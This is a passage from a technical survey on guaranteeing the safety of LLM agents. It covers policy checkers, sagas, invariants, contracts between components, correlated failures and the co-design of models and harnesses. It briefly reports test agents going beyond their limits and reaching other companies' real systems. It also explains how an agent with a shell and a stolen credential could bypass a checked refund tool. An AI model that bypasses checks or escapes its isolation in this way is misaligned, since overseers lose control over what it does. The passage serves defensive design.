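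Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for this setting, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL's policies cannot easily express them, so the result compares what the two systems can express, not their overall safety. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools with side effects. The other six depended wholly or partly on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a file.

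With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks present, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and CaMeLoT completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 harmless tasks for breaking a security policy. Checking in advance also requires a complete plan. The refund agent decides each step after reading the customer's latest reply, so a checker like ContrAgent, which follows calls as they happen, suits it better.

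### Undoing work across several systems

To handle Ana's claim, the agent may refund her, record the vase as damaged, book a courier to collect the pieces and email her the details. If the courier's system rejects the booking, the agent has already issued the refund and recorded the damage.

Within one database, a transaction solves this problem. The database keeps all the changes provisional until the program commits them, and discards them together if something fails. Other users never see a half-finished state. The shop can't do this because the payment company, the courier and the email provider run separate systems, and none of them will hold back its changes until the others are ready.

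Engineers instead pair each action $T_i$ with a compensating action $C_i$ that reverses its effect as far as possible, and call the whole sequence a saga. If the first $k$ actions succeed and the next one fails, the harness carries out

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

Compensation is weaker than a transaction because other people can see the intermediate state and act on it. Ana may already have spent the refund when the shop tries to charge her again. The compensating charge can also fail, so the harness must be able to retry it safely.

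An email has no real compensating action. Once the provider has delivered it, a server that the shop doesn't control has a copy, and Ana may have read it. The shop can send a correction, but she may have already acted on the first message. The practical solution is to do reversible work first and keep the email in a queue until everything else has succeeded. If an irreversible action has to come earlier, the harness can't return to the starting point after that action and should keep trying to complete the remaining steps.

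The harness should log completed actions and their compensations, because a summary of the agent's history might omit one. When it undoes an action, it should also add a clear note to the context. Otherwise the model, which can still read the earlier message reporting a successful refund, might tell Ana that her money is on the way.

Sagas don't prevent conflicts between agents that work at the same time. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is affordable on its own, but if both agents check the budget before either spends, together they exceed it by $5,000.

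In Sterling's solution, agents can only propose changes. A single component examines the proposals against the state of the whole system. He calls it a meta-agent, although its decisions follow a fixed checklist. It commits a change only if the new state satisfies all the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as total spending of at most $100,000. Let $I(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies all the invariants. If $I(s_0)$ holds at the start, and the component moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ only when $I(s_{t+1})$ holds, then $I(s_t)$ holds for every $t$, whatever the agents propose. The component also records each decision in a log whose entries nobody can delete.

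For the shop, this means sending all refunds on an order through one component that adds them up and pays them one at a time. The proof covers only the state that this component controls. If staff can also issue refunds through the payment company's website, the component's total may be wrong and its check may pass when it shouldn't.

### What the guarantees assume

The payment website example concerns complete mediation, the requirement that every route to an effect passes through the check. A shell makes this hard. Suppose the harness checks every call to `issue_refund`, but the agent also has a shell with network access and can read a file containing the payment credential. The agent could then pay a refund with a shell command, and a contract about `issue_refund` would not apply. NVIDIA therefore defines a boundary by the routes to an effect that an agent cannot bypass, and treats any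 other route as a design fault.

When an agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, a click carries little meaning by itself but can confirm a destructive operation, as Chen and colleagues explain in their survey. A rule based on click coordinates can't distinguish a "Cancel" button from a "Pay" button, so the check has to be in the application that receives the click.

The checks also depend on correct configuration. NVIDIA notes that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that agents under test had gone beyond their intended limits, in some cases reaching other companies' real systems. This is evidence that the agents' isolation depended on configuration elsewhere. To limit the effect of configuration errors, NVIDIA recommends that a system enter a safer state, chosen in advance, when a control is missing or outdated. The refund agent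 would refuse to pay. A machine that could cause harm by stopping suddenly may need to keep running under restrictions.

Even a correctly configured check enforces only what its policy states. Sterling acknowledges that his system will enforce a badly written invariant. An enforceable rule may also be stricter than intended. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to grade recorded customer-service conversations in three fields. Claude 3.7 achieved the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. The main reason was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks four times without a violation. If the rule was meant only as a formatting convention, a score of zero greatly overstates the problem.

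Finally, the checks depend on accurate data. ContrAgent's counters rely on the harness to report every event accurately. ContrAgent identifies untrusted values by matching them against earlier tool results, so it can miss one that the model has reworded. CaMeL's labels can also be wrong. Suppose the program sets a variable to "approved" unless an untrusted message contains a certain word. The variable's value depends on the message, but according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the interpreter can miss this kind of dependence and leave the value marked as trusted.

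False records are harder still to detect. If a courier mistakenly marks Ana's parcel as undelivered, the shop's agent may pay a refund that passes every check. The shop can find some of these errors by comparing its log each night with the payment company's statement and the courier's signed receipts. This is the end-to-end check that Saltzer and colleagues recommended for copied files. But the comparison happens after the refund is paid, so the shop still has to recover the money.

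## Combining component guarantees into a guarantee for the whole system

Each check around a tool call covers one step of the refund agent's work. The shop wants a guarantee that the agent handles the whole claim correctly, which means finding the right order, deciding within the rules, paying once and telling the customer the correct amount. The guarantees for single steps combine into this larger one only if each step delivers what the next one relies on. If they hold only with some probability, the guarantee for the whole claim also depends on whether the steps tend to fail on the same claims.

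### Joining contracts that always hold

Let $A$ be the assumption in a component's contract and $G$ the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if, for every possible execution $e$,

$$A(e) \implies G(e).$$

Suppose one component passes its output to another, and their contracts are $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$. An engineer can join them if the first guarantee implies the second assumption. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, also allow for a handoff condition $H$, which describes what happens between the two:

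$$G_1 \land H \implies A_2$$

Engineers then say that the first guarantee discharges the second assumption. The pair now has its own contract, which assumes $A_1$ and $H$ and guarantees $G_1$ and $G_2$. The engineer can add a third component in the same way, without having to look inside the first two again.

In the refund agent, the intake step might guarantee that the order number in its claim record exists, while the decision step assumes that the order belongs to the customer. The guarantee doesn't imply the assumption, because order 5102 exists but belongs to somebody else. The engineer can find this gap without running the agent, by comparing the written guarantee with the written assumption. She can close it by adding a handoff condition that the harness passes on only orders from the customer's login session.

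Bhardwaj and colleagues list three more conditions. The data types must match. The first component must not be allowed to do anything the second one prohibits, such as promising a voucher. And if the first component breaks a rule and then repairs its output, the repaired output must still satisfy the second component's assumptions. For example, if the intake step leaves out the value of the vase and the harness fills in zero, the record has the right format again, but the decision step may conclude that there is nothing to refund.

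### From "always" to "usually"

A language model may misread a complaint, so its contract needs a probability. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) wraps each model call in code that checks conditions on the input and the output. If a check fails, the code sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction, up to a set number of attempts. The contract's probability is the share of test runs in which every check passes. If the last attempt fails, the program can return a safe default or the model's raw output. The raw output may violate the next component's assumption, so a chain of contracts needs the safe default.

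Bhardwaj and colleagues use a finer definition, with hard rules the agent must never break and soft rules it may break briefly. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters $p$, $\delta$ and $k$ if each of two conditions holds with probability at least $p$: the agent breaks no hard rule during the session, and whenever the share of soft rules it obeys drops below $1 - \delta$, that share recovers within $k$ turns. For the shop, the refund limit would be a hard rule and the tone guide a soft one.

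The chain rule of probability gives the chance that two guarantees both hold:

$$P(G_1 \land G_2) = P(G_1) \times P(G_2 \mid G_1)$$

The probability that two components both succeed always equals the first component's success rate multiplied by the second's success rate on the cases where the first succeeded. Engineers often replace the second factor with a success rate that they measured separately, which is valid only if the second component does equally well whether or not the first succeeded. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the first version of their framework assumed this without testing it. Leoveanu-Condrei also multiplies the success rates of groups of checks as a simplification, but acknowledges that the groups may depend on each other.

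Showing that every input to the decision step satisfies its assumption $A_2$ doesn't justify multiplying the steps' success rates, because a success rate, unlike an implication, holds only for a particular mix of those inputs. Suppose the decision step is right on 95% of valid claims, and all its errors concern gift cards. If the intake step settles the simple claims itself and passes on mostly gift card claims, most of the decision step's answers can be wrong even though every input still satisfies $A_2$.

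### Four stages in a row

Suppose a claim passes through four stages, and each succeeds on 95% of claims. If their failures are independent, all four succeed on $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of claims. Without independence, the answer depends on how the failures overlap. If all four stages fail on the same 5% of claims, the system succeeds on 95%. If no two of them ever fail on the same claim, the failures add up to 20%, and the system succeeds on 80%. In general, for $m$ stages with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_m$,

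$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_i p_i - (m - 1)\right) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Nobody can tighten them without more information, because for each bound some pattern of failures reaches it exactly.

| Success rate of each stage | Stages | Worst case | If independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
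| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The worst case is zero when the average success rate is $1 - 1/m$ or lower. For example, if four stages each fail on a different quarter of the claims, there is no claim on which all four succeed. Long conversations make this worse because each turn adds stages. Ten turns with four stages each make forty stages, as in the last row.

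For four stages that each have a reliability of 0.95, assuming independence gives a figure only about 1.5 percentage points above the worst case. Multiplying the reliabilities is therefore a cautious estimate for a short chain of reliable stages, even if their failures are not independent. But assuming independence can be badly wrong when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

### Why shared failures help a chain and hurt a backup

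Suppose the shop has two checkers that read each proposed refund, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If they miss them independently, both miss 1%. Now suppose that whenever at least one checker misses a bad refund, both do so 90% of the time. If $x$ is the share that both miss, the share that at least one misses is $0.1 + 0.1 - x$, so

$$\frac{x}{0.2 - x} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.095.$$

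The second checker reduces the missed refunds from 10% to 9.5%, when the shop expected a reduction to 1%.

One quantity, the covariance $c$, accounts for the error in both designs. It is positive when two components tend to fail on the same cases:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + c$$

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2) + c$$

In this example $c$ is about 0.085. If the two components formed a chain in which both had to succeed, the overlap would raise the chain's success rate from 81% to 89.5%, because the failures would affect fewer cases. If one component were instead a backup for the other, the pair would fail more than nine times as often as independence predicts.

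The problem also arises when engineers multiply the effects of safety controls. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) measures a control's effect as the factor by which it lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Two controls that each lower it tenfold will together lower it a hundredfold only if their effects are separate. The paper allows multiplication as an approximation in that case and otherwise requires a joint model of the controls. Its "composition theorem" shows only that every valid failure path has a well-defined risk score, not that a system made of safe parts is safe.

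### What 18,000 missions showed

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how far two agents' failures coincide. In each task, one agent handed its work to another, and each had its own contract. The retail and finance tasks included applying a refund policy, adding up an order and screening a transaction against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results, so no model's judgement could create a correlation between the failures. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main measure before generating any confirmatory results.

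The first agent always ran Mistral's mistral-small-24b. The second ran either the same model, a smaller Mistral model, or a Google model. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions. When both agents ran the same model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those (90.0%).

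| Model of the second agent | Its failure rate | Both failed, when either did | Odds ratio | Succeeded when the first agent failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 | 8.0% |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 | 2.8% |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different vendor) | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 | 12.7% |

The odds ratio compares the odds that the second agent fails after the first one fails with the odds that it fails after the first one succeeds. A value of 1 means the two agents' failures are independent. Unlike the overlap in the third column, the odds ratio doesn't drop just because one agent fails more often than the other. The ministral-8b agent failed alone on 757 missions, which lowered its overlap with the first agent even though their failures remained closely associated.

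Changing the model reduced the association significantly, both here and in two other arrangements of agents. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable difference, since the fall in the odds ratio from 131 to 107 is within the range of chance. In one of the other arrangements, changing the vendor significantly reduced the odds ratio but not the overlap. The researchers had predicted that dependence would fall at both steps, and they report that this prediction failed. They tested only one alternative model from each vendor, so the result can't establish that vendors never matter. They also disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data. The same-model pair still had the strongest dependence on the measure they had registered.

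The last column, calculated from the published counts, may matter most to a shop that wants a backup. The ministral-8b agent's failures were less closely associated with the first agent's than a second copy's were. But it succeeded on even fewer of the missions that the first agent had failed than the second copy did, so a different model makes a poor backup if it is also weaker.

The two agents formed a chain, so their shared failures made the system more reliable than the product of their success rates predicts. Both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, while the product is 38%. One registered hypothesis describes the 38% figure as "anti-conservative" because the observed reliability exceeds it, but for a chain this means the figure is too cautious. The paper's mathematics shows that the dangerous error, overestimating reliability, arises with backups.

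In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can also cause the second one's, so shared weaknesses may not account for all of the 90.0% overlap. The arrangement with three separate workers avoids this problem because no worker saw another's output. Two of the workers always ran mistral-small-24b, and both failed 83% to 85% of the missions that at least one of them failed. That share hardly changed when the third worker ran a different model. With an overlap of 83%, the shop's two checkers would both miss about 9.1% of bad refunds instead of 9.5%.

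Part of the remaining overlap may come from differences in how hard the missions are. Suppose half the missions are easy and no agent fails them, while the other half are hard and each agent independently fails 80% of them. Each agent then fails 40% of all missions, and any two agents both fail 32%, twice what independence predicts, even though they share nothing but the missions. The experiment drew its missions from only six generators, so the differences in difficulty could be large. They would help explain why even the Mistral and Google models had an overlap of 79.4%.

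The 90.0% figure also comes from modest models on tasks they failed more than a third of the time. When the stronger Grok 4.5 took the first position, it failed 1.7% of missions, and the second agent, still mistral-small-24b, failed 5.9%. Of the 113 missions that at least one agent failed, both failed 33, or 29%. A shop therefore can't use the 90.0% figure in its own calculation. It has to run both checkers on the same bad refunds and count how many of the first one's misses the second catches.

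Other research suggests that components can fail together without sharing a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and others of a system that sorts network intrusions and hospital readmissions. Its three components were different kinds of conventional statistical model, not language models, but their joint error rate was 3.53 times the rate expected if they failed independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who described shared blind spots among agents from the same model family, but only qualitatively.

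### A floor that assumes no independence

The worst-case bound uses only the separate success rates. An engineer who also knows how often pairs of components succeed together can raise it. Suppose three components each succeed on 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. From the separate rates alone, the floor is zero. But within the 60% on which the first component succeeds, the second also succeeds on 46.5 percentage points and so does the third. These two portions have to overlap by at least

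$$46.5 + 46.5 - 60 = 33$$

points, so all three succeed on at least 33% of missions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. With $m$ components, there are $2^m$ possible patterns of success and failure. They use a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the lowest probability that all the components succeed, given any assignment of probabilities to these patterns that fits the measured rates. To allow for limited data, they replace each measured rate with a confidence interval, making the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true rates with at least 95% probability.

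The method was applied to four workers running the same model on 717 missions. The success rates of single workers and pairs were enough to certify that all four succeed on at least 24.55% of missions. Adding the rates at which groups of three succeeded together raised that lower bound to 41.16%. All four succeeded on 53.28% of the missions.

The workers in this test had run all 717 missions together, so the whole system's successes could also be counted directly. A standard 95% lower bound from that count is about 50%, better than the 41% from the linear program. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the count when the whole system has run from end to end. Their method is for engineers who can run parts of a system on the same missions but can't yet run all of it. It is also limited to small systems, because the number of possible patterns of success and failure grows from 16 with four components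 to more than $10^{15}$ with fifty.

Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence to the pair rates can overstate how often the whole system succeeds. In the example with three components, a common model predicts that all three succeed on 39% of missions, but another distribution with exactly the same single and pair rates gives 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data from this second distribution and used the fitted model to calculate 95% lower bounds. The bounds were correct in 36% of simulations with 250 missions but in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The floor from the linear program was correct in every simulation.

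### Certifying an agent while it runs

The calculations so far assume that a team fixes the number of missions before it starts. A team that watches a dashboard and stops as soon as the success rate looks good will too often certify a system that was merely lucky. Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a method in which the statistician places imaginary bets. Suppose the shop wants evidence that the agent handles more than 80% of claims correctly. The statistician starts with $1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. If the true success rate is 80%, the average multiplier is

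$$0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1,$$

so the money doesn't grow on average. The shop issues the certificate when the amount reaches $20, for example after 26 successes in a row. If the chance of success never exceeds 80%, the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, however often the shop looks.

The bets use only the outcome of the whole claim, so it doesn't matter how the components depend on each other. But the certificate covers only past performance, so the shop needs a separate alarm for a later decline. In one test, the certificate remained in force through 340 consecutive failures, which is correct because the money had already reached the threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues also limit every certificate to the model versions, arrangement of agents and mix of tasks for which the data were collected, so a shop that replaces its model has to start again.

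### Whether safety requires three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) uses the chain rule to argue for a three-layer design. Its example is a care home robot that a caregiver tells to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The user layer checks the robot's plan against the request, the caregiver's authority and the home's policies. The operational layer checks current conditions and blocks the visit to Room 15 because of a clinical procedure. The functional layer controls the robot's movement and limits its speed and force. Each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption.

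Let $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the three guarantees hold. The system is safe if all of them do, so

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_U \times p_{O \mid U} \times p_{F \mid OU} \ge \max(0,\; p_U + p_O + p_F - 2).$$

Here $p_{O \mid U}$ is the operational layer's success rate on plans for which the user layer's guarantee held, and $p_{F \mid OU}$ is the functional layer's success rate on plans for which the user and operational layers' guarantees both held. Both the equation and the floor hold without any assumption of independence. With three layers at 0.95, the floor is 0.85.

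The paper also offers a tighter bound. Let $b = p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$ be the simple floor, and let $q_{UO}$, $q_{UF}$ and $q_{OF}$ be the probabilities that the two layers in each pair fail on the same run. The tighter bound adds all three to the floor:

$$P(\text{safe}) \ge b + q_{UO} + q_{UF} + q_{OF}$$

This is false in general. Suppose all three layers fail on the same 10% of runs. Each $p$ is 0.9 and each of the three pair terms is 0.1, so the formula gives $2.7 - 2 + 0.3 = 1$, or perfect safety, even though the system fails on 10% of runs. The formula is correct only if the three layers never all fail on the same run. Adding any two of the pair terms instead of all three always gives a valid lower bound, which here is 0.9.

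A common cause can produce this kind of triple failure. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that when one language model underlies several layers, positive correlation makes their bounds too cautious but still valid. This is true of the simple floor but not of the tighter bound. They also point out that using a different model in each layer would leave some correlation, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer processes the same plan.

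The argument that three layers are necessary is based on when information becomes available. The user layer has to approve a plan before the robot acts, and can do so before the robot observes anything. Confirming that a corridor is clear requires sensor data, and a trajectory doesn't exist until the robot moves. According to this argument, any adequate design therefore needs at least three separately certified stages, one for each kind of information.

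But the paper also counts a single component that makes the three checks in turn as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. No single component could then be a counterexample, so "structurally required" is partly a result of the definition. The paper responds that hidden boundaries prevent engineers from measuring each layer's probability, but a single program could log the result of each check, and an engineer could estimate all three probabilities from the log. The argument therefore supports making the checks at the right times and recording their results, but it doesn't show that three independently certified layers are needed.

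The layers are also less separate in time than the argument requires. Whether the shop may pay a refund depends on the order record, so the refund agent has to look up that record before anyone can finish the policy check. The robot may have to make a new plan when it finds furniture in the way, and the user layer then judges a plan that depends on observations. In Bensalem and colleagues' design, the operational layer keeps checking conditions while the robot moves, even though they argue that this layer can't merge with the functional layer because the verdict on current conditions has to be fixed before movement starts.

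The conditional probabilities also limit how modular the result can be. An engineer measures $p_{O \mid U}$ on plans that satisfy the user layer's guarantee. If she replaces the language model that writes the plans, the operational layer receives a different mix of plans, and its success rate may change even if its code stays the same. Bensalem and colleagues accept that a new model requires new estimates. They report no experiments and describe their formulas as a target for certification, not certificates a company could use today.

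### Two harmless capabilities and a forbidden one

The calculations so far assume that the system is safe when every component meets its contract, but a system can do harm even when every component has passed its own safety check. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a system by its capabilities and the rules for what they make possible in combination. The closure of a set of capabilities, written $\text{cl}$, contains the set and everything the rules allow the system to reach from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

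The smallest example has two harmless capabilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, a forbidden one, $f$, and a single rule that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together make $f$ possible. Then

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \text{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\},$$

$$\text{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

An agent with only $u_1$ and an agent with only $u_2$ are each safe alone, but not together. In the shop, $u_1$ might be reading customers' addresses, $u_2$ posting on the shop's public website, and $f$ publishing those addresses.

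This example is enough to prove that safety is non-compositional in Spera's sense. He says he kept it minimal on purpose, and that logicians and security researchers have long known of similar effects. He also shows that an engineer might miss the problem because a diagram in which each arrow leads from one capability to another can't represent the rule without an extra node for the combination.

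Despite the theorem, engineers can still check an assembled system if they have the list of rules. A program can quickly compute the closure and report whether $f$ has become reachable. The hard part is writing the list, because the program can't find a dangerous combination that nobody has described.

Spera also writes that better component design can't fix the failure, which goes too far. The shop could replace its posting tool with one that publishes only stock levels and opening hours, so that no combination with customer data leads to $f$. It could also give the existing tool a contract that assumes the text contains no personal data. An engineer who connected the tool to an agent that reads addresses would then see that nothing ensures this assumption holds. The theorem shows that checking components in isolation is not enough, but an assume-guarantee contract also specifies what a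 component requires of its surroundings.

The theorem also doesn't show how often harmful combinations occur. Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Most such steps are presumably ordinary, like the one in his travel example, where an agent can book a flight only after it has both compared prices and checked the visa requirements.

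### Claims that nobody can verify an agent

Franco and Gershenson (2026) reach a broader conclusion in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They choose a dangerous program $q$ and also count as dangerous every program that behaves identically to it. They call an agent unsafe on an input if the agent ever asks the computer to run one of these programs.

They then construct a "relay" agent. Given an input $x$, it first runs a harmless program $p$ on $x$. If $p$ finishes, the agent runs $q$. If $p$ runs forever, the agent never reaches $q$. The agent is therefore unsafe on $x$ exactly when $p$ finishes on $x$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish. For a suitable choice of $p$, an algorithm that correctly predicted the relay agent's safety on every input would solve this problem, so no such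 algorithm exists.

The proof rules out a method that always gives the correct answer for every agent or every input, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular agents. The relay needs a tool that can run any program, which an agent whose only tool is a refund form doesn't have. An engineer can list everything that agent can request and prove a limit on what it pays out. A checker can also avoid the problem by refusing every program it can't show to be harmless, though it will then refuse some harmless ones.

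Real agents also have limited memory and time. Franco and Gershenson accept that this makes safety decidable in principle, but they show that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. If the harness stops every program after 60 seconds, running $p$ in isolation for a minute shows whether it finishes in time. But an agent that chains many such programs, each depending on the results of the last, can have far more possible histories than anyone could test. An engineer who adds a shell to the refund agent therefore gives up the short list of possible requests that made a proof practical.

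## Keeping layers separate or designing them together

The payment service enforces the refund agent's $100 limit the same way whichever model, prompt or harness the shop uses. Some engineers want every boundary in an agent system to be this independent. Others argue that a model and its harness affect each other too much to be designed separately, and that developers should design or even train them together.

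### The case for separate layers

If the boundaries hold, the shop can replace its model without touching the payment service, and an auditor can check the refund limit by reading one program. When a refund goes wrong, the records at each boundary show which component broke its contract and who has to repair it. Under Schuler and colleagues' proposal, engineers who change one learned component would retest only that component and its contracts with neighbouring components. This is safe only if the contracts cover everything those neighbouring components rely on.

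Wireless engineers had a similar dispute in the early 2000s, when many researchers wanted to speed up networks by letting the layers adapt to one another. *A Cautionary Perspective on Cross Layer Design* (Kawadia and Kumar, 2005) replied that such shortcuts bring short-term gains but weaken the architecture, which matters more in the long run. One of its examples is Claude Shannon's theorem about compressing a message and then adding redundancy to protect it from transmission errors. Shannon proved that, for a broad class of channels, engineers can design these two steps separately with almost no loss, so a network card doesn't have to be built for a particular application.

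Nobody has proved such a theorem for models and harnesses. The mismatch between Qwen and the Goose harness suggests that no general version could be true, at least with today's interfaces.

### Two histories that look the same

*Neither Layer Alone*, a position paper by Shen (2026), argues that an agent which works across many sessions needs its layers designed together. Suppose its harness has stored the instruction "email the vendor after confirming approval". The approval may still be valid, or a later decision may have replaced it. The model receives the same text in both cases, because the harness didn't store the approval's source or date, or whether anything had superseded it.

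Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two histories, and let $\phi$ be the harness's procedure for turning a history into text. Then

$$\phi(h_1) = \phi(h_2) = o.$$

The model's choice depends only on $o$, so it sends the email with the same probability $q$ in both histories. If sending is right in the first and wrong in the second, the model fails with probability $1 - q$ in the first and $q$ in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the model fails at least half the time in one of the two histories. A more capable model can't avoid this, because it can only change $q$.

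The argument assumes that no action is safe in both histories. But if the agent has a tool for looking up approvals, it can check again before it sends anything, and the result will show which history occurred. The argument therefore applies fully only when the agent can't check or has no reason to. Even when the agent can check, a date is useful, because rechecking every stored fact wastes time and money.

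Where the argument applies, the harness must give the model different text for the two histories. The harness's engineers can do that alone by adding a field that marks the approval as superseded. The model must also respond correctly to the field, and training it to do so would be a form of joint design. But the harness could instead block the email in code whenever the approval is out of date, which would work with any model.

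Shen treats the interface, a contract between model and harness, as a precondition for joint design rather than its result, and says it should survive upgrades on either side. An engineer who follows Parnas could accept nearly all of this, because the paper's main recommendation is a richer interface that developers on each side can build to.

In that interface, the harness supplies each stored fact with its source, date, period of validity and confidence. The model returns its conclusion with a source and, when a tool call fails, the type of failure. Each tool's registration declares whether repeating a call has further effects and whether another call can undo them. These are separate questions, since staff can delete a comment on an order even though repeating the call adds a second one. Setting a status twice has the same effect as setting it once, but it may be impossible to undo. The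 paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how reliably current models would use the extra fields.

Fixing such an interface too early also has a drawback. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, warn of "agentic ossification", in which early interface choices become almost impossible to change. Their main concern is robots, vehicles and medical devices, which stay in service for years while AI models change within weeks. A shop can update its software much more easily, but a protocol that thousands of companies share is harder to revise.

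### Composing tasks instead of components

Another option is to draw the boundaries around tasks. A task maps inputs to outputs and has criteria for judging the outputs. The refund agent's tasks might be finding the order, assessing the evidence and writing the reply. Each has its own prompt, tools and model, which engineers can change together as long as the task still passes its tests.

This follows Parnas's rule of hiding the decisions most likely to change, and it makes faults easier to locate. An engineer can tell that the agent found the wrong order, but often can't tell whether the prompt was at fault, because a better model might have succeeded with the same prompt.

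Composing tasks works best if a better task always makes a better system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) states this as a formal assumption. If $p_1, \dots, p_L$ are the performances of the modules, the performance of the whole is

$$P = h(p_1, \dots, p_L),$$

where $h$ increases with each $p_i$, and giving one module a better model never makes another module worse. The paper adopts this assumption to make its analysis possible. It failed in the photo-captioning system, where correcting the detector's output led to a worse caption.

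The shop therefore has to test the whole agent as well as each task. But *Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents* points out that an agent can score well from end to end with brittle routines that work only on the tested tasks. Developers need separate evidence about the parts to claim that those parts will work in new combinations.

### Tuning several parts together

If improving each part separately is unreliable, developers can try to improve the parts together. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, explains why this is difficult in a compound AI system, which is a system of several interacting components. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but they can't carry that calculation through components such as a search engine or a program.

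*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by learning a separate score for each component. The score predicts how the component's output will affect the final result, so Optimas can improve the component without running the whole system at every step. Changing one component can make the other scores inaccurate, so Optimas keeps adjusting them. It accepts a change only if the whole system does better on a small validation set.

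Optimas improved all five systems in the test and beat the best rival method by a relative 11.9% on average. It needed the equivalent of about 710 runs of the whole system per task. Some rival methods made systems worse. For example, TextGrad, which revises prompts using written feedback, lowered a question-answering system's score from 33.8 to 24.9.

The proof for Optimas guarantees only that the method stops at a design that no change to a single component would improve. Suppose the model and the harness both express refunds in dollars, and the shop would do better if both used cents. Changing only one of them makes every refund wrong by a factor of 100, so a method that changes one component at a time and keeps only improvements would never switch both to cents.

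WHALE, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), alternates between training a small model and searching for better harness code. In three fields, it scored 7.7 to 24.4 percentage points higher than tuning only the model or only the harness. On mathematics problems, alternating frequently reached 24.8%, while training the model in one long phase and then searching for harness code in another reached 15.6%. In a long phase, the model or harness adapts too closely to a version of the other that later changes. The scores are the best that each run achieved on the test set, so they are probably somewhat too high.

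*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how tuning one part of an agent system can undo the benefit of tuning another. The researchers used an automated search to fit a harness to a Qwen model on seven types of office and software tasks, then trained Qwen on successful runs by Gemini, a stronger model. The table gives average success rates.

| Model | Original harness | Harness fitted to Qwen |
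|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 29.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen trained on Gemini's runs | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini | 84.4% | 93.6% |

The same kind of training helped Qwen in the original harness and hurt it in the fitted one. It gave Qwen some of Gemini's knowledge, but also a planning style that Qwen couldn't carry out and that no longer suited the harness. In one payroll task, Qwen found the right answer but kept rechecking it and never submitted it. A method in which Gemini rewrote only the step where Qwen had gone wrong reached 79.7%, but the gain over 78.0% could be due to chance.

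The last row of the table supports the other side. The harness fitted to Qwen also helped Gemini, so fitting a harness to one model doesn't necessarily make it useless for another.

Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure in *JoMoHa*. They trained two models in long alternating phases, one to perform simulated household tasks and the other to write the harness code. The success rate rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5% over three more stages. To find the cause, they tested two versions of the task model, each with and without the same saved harness.

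| Task model | Without the saved harness | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later version | 48.0% | 31.0% |

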